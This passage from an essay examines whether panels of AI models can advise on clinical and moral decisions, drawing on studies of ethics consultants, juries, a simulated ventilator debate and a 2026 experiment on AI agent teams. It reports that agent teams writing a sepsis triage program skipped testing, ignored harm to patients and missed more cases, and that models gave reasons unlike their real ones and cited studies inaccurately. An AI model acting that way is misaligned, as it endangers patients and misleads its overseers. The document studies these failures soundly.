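The influence of personal preference is the most worrying finding, especially for hospitals that rely on a single consultant. However, the survey is over thirty years old, and only 62 percent of the respondents were ethics consultants. A model that matched one consultant on all seven cases would probably disagree with many others on six of them, so a fair comparison of models with consultants needs a large group of consultants and a record of how their answers split.

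Consultants also rely on different sources. Kusterbeck describes a 2024 survey in which Turner and colleagues asked 95 ethics consultants and educators which references they used. They named 451 references, but only one respondent named each of 315 of them. Some of this variety is harmless, because different textbooks make the same point. But two statements by professional societies define "potentially inappropriate treatment" differently, and consultants can cite them to support different advice about ending life support.

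Even experts who grade ethics consultations often disagree about which ones are good. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a tool for scoring a consultation from its written record. Magnus reports in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* that raters agreed 43 percent of the time when they scored a consultation on a four-point scale and 74 percent of the time when they could only pass or fail it.

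If the raters used every score equally often, they would agree by chance 25 percent of the time on the four-point scale and 50 percent of the time on pass or fail, so kappa would be about 0.24 and 0.48 respectively. Kappa would be lower if they favoured some scores. More training can improve agreement, but the tool measures only what the consultant wrote down, and a consultant can write a careful note after a poor conversation.

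A randomized trial that Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003 measured how ethics consultations affected patients. Intensive care patients whose treatment had caused a conflict over values received either an ethics consultation or the usual care. The consultant helped the people involved to review the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes and the expected quality of life, and to resolve their disagreement or at least state it clearly.

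Nanavaty reports in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* that, among patients who died in hospital, those in the ethics consultation group had spent an average of 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 in the other group, and 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2. Nanavaty also reports that the consultations did not affect mortality and that families did not feel coerced by the consultant.

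These results are encouraging, but less treatment isn't necessarily more ethical. The trial counted life support as "nonbeneficial" if the patient later died in hospital, which nobody at the bedside could have known for certain. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) used a similar definition, limited to patients who had already spent five days in intensive care. Suppose a dying man wants three more days on a ventilator so that his daughter can fly in to see him. Those days are nonbeneficial by either definition, and a consultant who talked him out of them would make the results look better.

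In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 48 studies, which measured many different outcomes, few of them with validated tools. They report that people in the field consider a reduction in nonbeneficial treatment an unreliable measure, because it can miss what the patient valued. They suggest that an outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or avoids harms that patients and clinicians both want to avoid.

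A hospital could hold a model panel to that standard by asking patients or families afterwards whether the decision fitted the patient's values. Few hospitals seem to ask this even about human consultants. Fox and colleagues found that 19 percent of hospitals formally evaluated their ethics service, down from 28 percent in 2000. Of those that did, only 8 percent mentioned surveying the people involved.

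### What gives a jury's verdict its standing

Even a good verdict isn't binding unless whoever gives it has the right to decide. A convicted defendant may believe, even correctly, that the jury was wrong, but most people would still say that the jury was entitled to decide. One argument for this is that jurors are the defendant's peers, are answerable for what they do, and have heard both sides. Panels of AI models meet these conditions to very different degrees.

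Jurors are peers partly because they reflect the community's views and partly because they live under the law they apply. Developers could approximate the community's views by choosing models that divide as the public does, although models tend to settle on one verdict where people split. But a juror who decides that the woman with the kitchen knife acted unreasonably may one day have to meet the same standard, while a model will never have to defend itself physically or in court, even if it is told to speak as a nurse or a neighbour.

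Hospital ethics consultants aren't the patient's peers either. The AMA's *Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* says a committee should include at least one community representative, but Fox and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the people who did consultations were laypeople. This is another reason to keep the consultants' role advisory.

Jurors are less answerable than the argument suggests. They swear an oath and give their verdict in open court, but they usually give no reasons, and a court can't punish them for reaching the wrong verdict. They are answerable mainly in that they have to live with the verdict among people who may know how they voted. A model can give reasons on request, but these may not be the ones that produced its verdict, and it loses nothing if the verdict is wrong. Someone else has to answer for the verdict, such as the developer who chose the models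 or the hospital that used them, and they can do so only if they can find out what the panel advised. Even with human consultants, about 19 percent of consultations did not appear in the patient's medical record.

Hearing the parties is the condition that model panels could most easily meet. They now usually read a file someone else wrote, whereas jurors watch witnesses being cross-examined. Ethics consultants fall in between. Fox and colleagues found that 91 percent of services often or always spoke one-on-one with clinical staff, and 70 percent did so with patients or families. Only 31 percent often or always held group meetings that included the patient.

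Software could improve on this by letting each party submit an account, read the others' and reply before the panel votes. The panel would then have the information a hearing provides. But people also want a hearing because it shows them respect, and a patient may not feel respected by a panel of models, even if they read her statement carefully.

A model panel could therefore gain a small part of a jury's standing, but not enough to justify binding decisions. A legislature could make the panel's verdicts binding anyway, as some states have done for ethics committees. Their authority would then come from the legislature, which would have to explain why it had given the decision to models.

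### When the panel only advises

Someone who wants to use model panels in hospitals could reply that advice needs no standing. A physician can use the result of a blood test, even though the test isn't the patient's peer and can't hear her side. On this view, a physician who reads a panel's opinion, checks its reasons and then decides with the patient keeps the authority to decide, and the panel only needs to give good advice.

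This is right in principle, but it assumes the physician really does decide. The AMA's 1997 report lists undue deference to ethics "experts" among the risks of consultation. Deference is especially likely in hospitals that see only a few ethics cases a year, where staff get little practice telling good advice from bad. The argument also makes the quality of the advice more important, and that quality is hard to measure even for human consultants.

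A hospital could check whether physicians defer to the panel by running a training exercise in which some recommendations are clearly wrong and counting how many the physicians reject. This would be better than counting how often they depart from the panel's recommendations in real cases, where a low number might only mean that the advice is good.

The panel could also give people less to defer to by setting out the options and the strongest objection to each, without choosing one. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) studies a German hospital service that follows a similar facilitation model, in which the consultant helps the participants work through the problem and doesn't have to recommend anything.

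### Two panels on the same ventilators

A simulated debate can be useful in this way even if nobody should trust its vote. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a system called ADEPT and used it to stage two debates about an English health system with 32 ventilators for 58 patients. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, played all six characters on each panel. The characters made opening statements, replied to each other and voted in secret on four rules:

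- **Reassessment.** Patients with the best chance of survival get ventilators, but an independent triage committee reassesses them every 48 hours and may give a ventilator to someone else if a patient gets worse.
- **Tie-break lottery.** Chance of survival determines the order, and a lottery settles ties for the last ventilator. People from deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
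- **No reallocation.** Patients keep their ventilators unless treatment becomes futile.
- **Essential workers.** This works like reassessment, with extra points for essential workers.

Zohny changed two of the six characters between the debates.

| Character | Vote on first panel | Vote on second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive care nurse | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
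| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | No reallocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not on panel |
| Deontologist | Not on panel | No reallocation |
| Legal arbiter | Not on panel | Tie-break lottery |

Both panels chose the tie-break lottery by four votes to two, though changing the members may have changed the reasons for the verdict and the coalition behind it. Three of the four characters who sat on both panels switched their votes, although the paper's abstract says all four changed their final positions. On the first panel, the consequentialist estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than rules that never reallocate. On the second, it also counted lost public trust, lawsuits and harm to staff, and preferred the lottery.

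Zohny thinks the new characters' arguments about law and duty influenced these switches, which is plausible. But each panel debated only once, with a setting that lets o3's answers vary, so the original six characters might also have voted differently in a second debate. Even if the four continuing characters had kept their first votes, the lottery would still have led in the second panel, with three votes to two for reassessment and one for no reallocation. Since o3 played every character, both majorities may also reflect its tendency to favour compromises.

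The arguments also need checking, because the care ethicist cited studies inaccurately and the consequentialist never explained where its new figures came from. Zohny calls the system's outputs "provocations for further human reflection and scrutiny, not authoritative pronouncements". A health board could reasonably raise the legal arbiter's objection with its own lawyers, but it should not be more confident in the lottery because of the two matching votes.

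### When responsibility is shared

An advisory panel adds people and models that might catch a mistake, but each may leave that to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students talked over an intercom from separate rooms and heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

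Each student was much less likely to help in a group, but the victim might have been almost as safe as with a single bystander. If five bystanders each have an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. Having more bystanders can make up for each one being less likely to help, provided that any one of them can solve the problem alone.

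Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that adding members to a team of AI agents did not make up for it. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, while a missed case was fatal.

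The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but the agents couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95 percent meant catching at least 27 of them, and treating 27 people would raise the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the cost limit.

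The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

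Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

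Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points. Having the manager write a safety document for the team raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. Doing both was also the most reliable option, since a lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The lead received both a duty and the power to act on it, so the experiment can't show whether the duty alone would have been enough.

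Assigned duties also affect how human groups behave. On research ethics boards, the members assigned to present a protocol do much of the talking, while many others say little. Appointing a safety lead could similarly make the rest of the team even less attentive.

The causes probably differ between people and models. A bystander may assume that someone else has already called for help or may fear looking foolish, and being in a group may make a harmful choice less stressful. Each agent in the programming team had received one part of the program and mostly stayed within it. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, developers usually want agents to respect the limits of their task, so training an agent to ignore those limits could create other dangers.

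A moral panel is at less risk if every model judges the whole case and no model's prompt mentions the others. The risk is greater if the panel divides the work, for instance by giving one model the consent form, another the scientific design and a third the risks to patients. Each model could do its part well while none checked whether the benefits justified the risks, a comparison that human research boards often skip too. A lead model that read the whole file and could delay the verdict might catch the omission. But it would be responsible only in the sense that it had been assigned a task, so the hospital would still need to name a person who answers to the patient.
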